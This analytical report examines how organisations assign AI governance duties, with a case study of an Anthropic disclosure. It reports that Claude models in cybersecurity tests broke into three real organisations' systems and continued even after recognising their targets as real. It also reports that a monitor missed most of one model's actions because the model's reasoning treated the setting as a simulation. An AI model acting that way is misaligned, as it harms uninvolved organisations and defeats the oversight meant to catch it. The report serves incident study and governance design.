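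A company may still be working on a problem that its bounty excludes. OpenAI's original reason is sensible, since a programmer can often fix a coding flaw in an afternoon, while reducing a bias may take months of research. The rules also do not specify who fixes a reported problem. They mainly show that the companies' channels for receiving reports do not follow any one published definition. Chris Sestito, head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that it would be a mistake to sort issues too casually into "the bias side" and "the content side".

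### Who holds AI governance duties?

Most organisations that use AI have no alignment team and may have no ethics team either. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey by the IAPP, an association for privacy specialists, to find which department is mainly responsible for governing AI. ISACA, an association for specialists in IT audit, risk and security, later ran a poll on who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports on who decides whether to buy or adopt AI.

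| Survey | Respondents | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinella and colleagues | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, spring 2024 | Which function has primary responsibility for AI governance? | Privacy 22%; legal and compliance 22%; IT 17%; data governance 10%; ethics and compliance 6%; security 5% |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 "digital trust professionals", 2026 | Who is ultimately responsible if AI causes harm or a serious error? | Board or executives 28%; don't know 20%; chief information or technology officer 18%; chief information security officer 13% |
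| Schellman | Sample size not stated in its summary, 2026 | Who decides on AI purchases and adoption? | Chief information officer or head of IT 42%; chief data or AI officer 16%; chief executive 10% |

The three questions differ, so their answers can all be true of the same company. For example, the head of IT may buy a hiring tool, the privacy office may write the rules for using it, and the board may be accountable when the tool rejects the wrong people.

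Security departments rarely lead AI governance, but they are often involved. In an IAPP (2025) infographic on the same survey, 53% of respondents said that security already had additional responsibility for AI governance or that they expected it to, and 35% said the same of ethics. Sentinella and colleagues found "no clear best practice" for where to put an AI governance team, and Ashley Casovan, one of the report's contributors, later told AdExchanger that there was no "consistent model yet".

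Privacy may do well in this survey partly because a privacy association ran it. The figures also date from 2024, before many organisations had deployed AI agents. ISACA's sample is larger and more recent, and its most worrying result is that a fifth of respondents did not know who would be responsible. ISACA also found that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. In another summary, it reports that 43% were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. These are individuals' impressions, and someone in a large company may not know about a plan that exists.

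### How Anthropic's account of the Claude incidents changed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were taking tests in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of information. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside firm, Irregular, was connected to the internet because of what Anthropic described as a misunderstanding between the two companies.

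After OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations four days later. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. The tested models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

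At first, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) A day later, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He drew the same lessons from the incidents as he had from OpenAI's break-in, which he had called more a story about containment than about an attacker.

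A month later, Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In September it published a full study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident from January and withdrew part of the July account. That account had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

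Part of the evidence came from replaying the tests with altered information. When researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model had originally stopped on its own after identifying the target as real, but it carried on in most replays.

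Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own, tried to hide what they were doing or worked together. It thinks a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents, but also that a model should behave well when other protections fail. The incidents were therefore failures of both containment and alignment.

### The same incidents under three definitions

The table applies three definitions to the incidents. The teams it lists are inferred for a company with separate alignment, safeguards and security staff, and do not describe how Anthropic organised its investigation.

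| Definition | Classification | Likely lead | Likely to be consulted | What could be missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British government, 2023 | Safety: AI harmed others, and no malicious actor attacked the AI | Alignment | Security and Irregular | The open connection, if the lead looks mainly at the model |
| Lin and colleagues | Safety: the harm was unintended, and no human adversary was involved | Alignment, or the staff who run the tests | Security | The model's own choices, if staff treat the event as an accident |
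| Cisco | Both: security includes accountability for what agents do, and safety includes alignment with human values | Security for access and records; alignment for the model's behaviour | Safeguards | Anything that each lead expects the other to handle |

For the organisations whose computers Claude broke into, this was a security incident. But the British definition of AI security covers attacks *on* AI systems, so a break-in *by* an AI system counts as a safety problem. A company that followed the definition literally could leave its security specialists in a supporting role, although they probably know best how to trace a break-in and warn its victims.

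A different weakness of the intent-based definition is that it could take too long to apply, since an incident team needs a leader on the first day. If an AI system can also be an adversary, as in Google DeepMind's classification, the choice of lead team could depend on what Claude knew. Between July and September, Anthropic changed its mind about what Claude knew, after replaying the tests and examining the models' internal activity. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

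Cisco's definitions fit the facts better because they involve both teams from the start. Its taxonomy fits less well because it starts with an attacker's goals, and the people who set up the tests did not want to harm the three organisations. A reporting form based on the taxonomy might have no suitable box for a model that goes too far while doing its assigned task.

An ethicist might also ask whether it is acceptable to run tests that could harm people who never agreed to take part. None of the three classifications would clearly assign that question to anyone.

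### Documented gaps and plausible ones

The clearest documented gap was between two companies, Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which knew that the test environment was open to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every connection before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem. It also acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. ISO/IEC 42001's control on dividing responsibilities among partners is meant for this kind of situation, but a written division helps only if someone does the checks.

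A second gap was inside Anthropic, which admits that a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Its security team began the effort in April 2026. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of the test records, and did so afterwards.

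Anthropic uses "security" in two senses in that admission. It calls the incidents a failure of operational security, but says its "internal security posture" did not contribute to them. Both statements can be true if the second refers only to Anthropic's own systems, since the tests ran on Irregular's systems. But a security team responsible only for its own company's systems has no reason to inspect a partner's test environment.

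Anthropic also describes choosing between alignment and convenience when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included early versions of tasks that taught the model to accept legitimate limits, and the second's did not. Employees found the second much more usable, and it did only slightly worse in alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it. In September Anthropic said that removing those tasks was a mistake and had probably made the model less aligned. It does not say who made the decision, so the case is evidence of a bad trade-off but not necessarily of unclear ownership.

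There is no evidence that the words "safety" and "security" caused any of these gaps. The alignment staff may have assumed that the security team had checked the connections, or both teams may have relied on Irregular, but Anthropic reports neither.

Other failures are plausible but undocumented. A researcher might send a jailbreak to one of Anthropic's two addresses and never hear back because the right team reads the other. At OpenAI, staff might pass a report between the safety and security programmes until the flaw has caused harm. A company that buys a hiring tool might assign the tool's security to one department and its privacy to another, but assign nobody to test whether it treats women fairly. The surveys make this last kind of failure believable but don't measure how often it happens.

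### One team, one owner or one review

Merging teams is the simplest remedy for problems that neither of two departments owns. In an article on its poll, ISACA argues for adding AI to existing cybersecurity practices, including incident response, training and reports to the board. Staff at a hospital that did this could report a chatbot failure to the same team whatever its cause.

But the merged team would probably keep the habits of its largest group. Security specialists may spend little time on bias, and a department that handles urgent break-ins every week can easily postpone slower problems. Energy use would also fit badly, because it has no incidents to respond to. Anthropic's effort in the spring put many people to work on one goal without merging teams, and they still overlooked risks outside that goal. Pausing most new features was a considerable sacrifice even for a temporary arrangement.

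Naming an owner for each risk costs less and leaves existing teams in place. Schellman recommends giving one executive ultimate accountability for AI governance, with advice from security, legal, product and other departments. It warns that the executive who approves an AI purchase often also answers for its failures, and so has a reason to rate the risk as low. This conflict of interest is real, though Schellman certifies companies against ISO standards and so stands to gain if they adopt more formal governance.

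Making one person responsible for external test environments might have helped most in the Claude tests, because that person would have had to confirm that the environments had no internet access. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the isolation before each evaluation, specify which systems are in scope and monitor runs as they happen. This assigns responsibility for the checks, but it would not have made the models behave less recklessly.

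Assigning owners by risk also depends on a good list of risks. If nobody lists "a test that reaches real companies", that risk has no owner. If the list is too long, ten people may each own a small part of an incident without any of them having the authority to stop the tests.

In a joint incident review, alignment, safeguards and security staff look at the same records and each propose repairs, without first having to agree on how to label the incident. The Claude case shows why this can help. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the setting as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Alignment researchers need to tell the people who build monitors that a model's reasoning can be biased, and to find out which monitors rely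 on it.

However, reviews are slow and expensive, and they begin after the harm has occurred. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a second look. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to an investigation of at least eight weeks. Openness can also conflict with victims' privacy. Anthropic released one transcript but withheld others to protect the affected organisations.

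The last two remedies, a named owner and a joint review, work better together than alone. The owner can close a connection before a test begins, and the teams can use the review to find out why a model misused one. Someone also needs to own the review's findings, or the teams may agree on what went wrong and then each wait for another to fix it.
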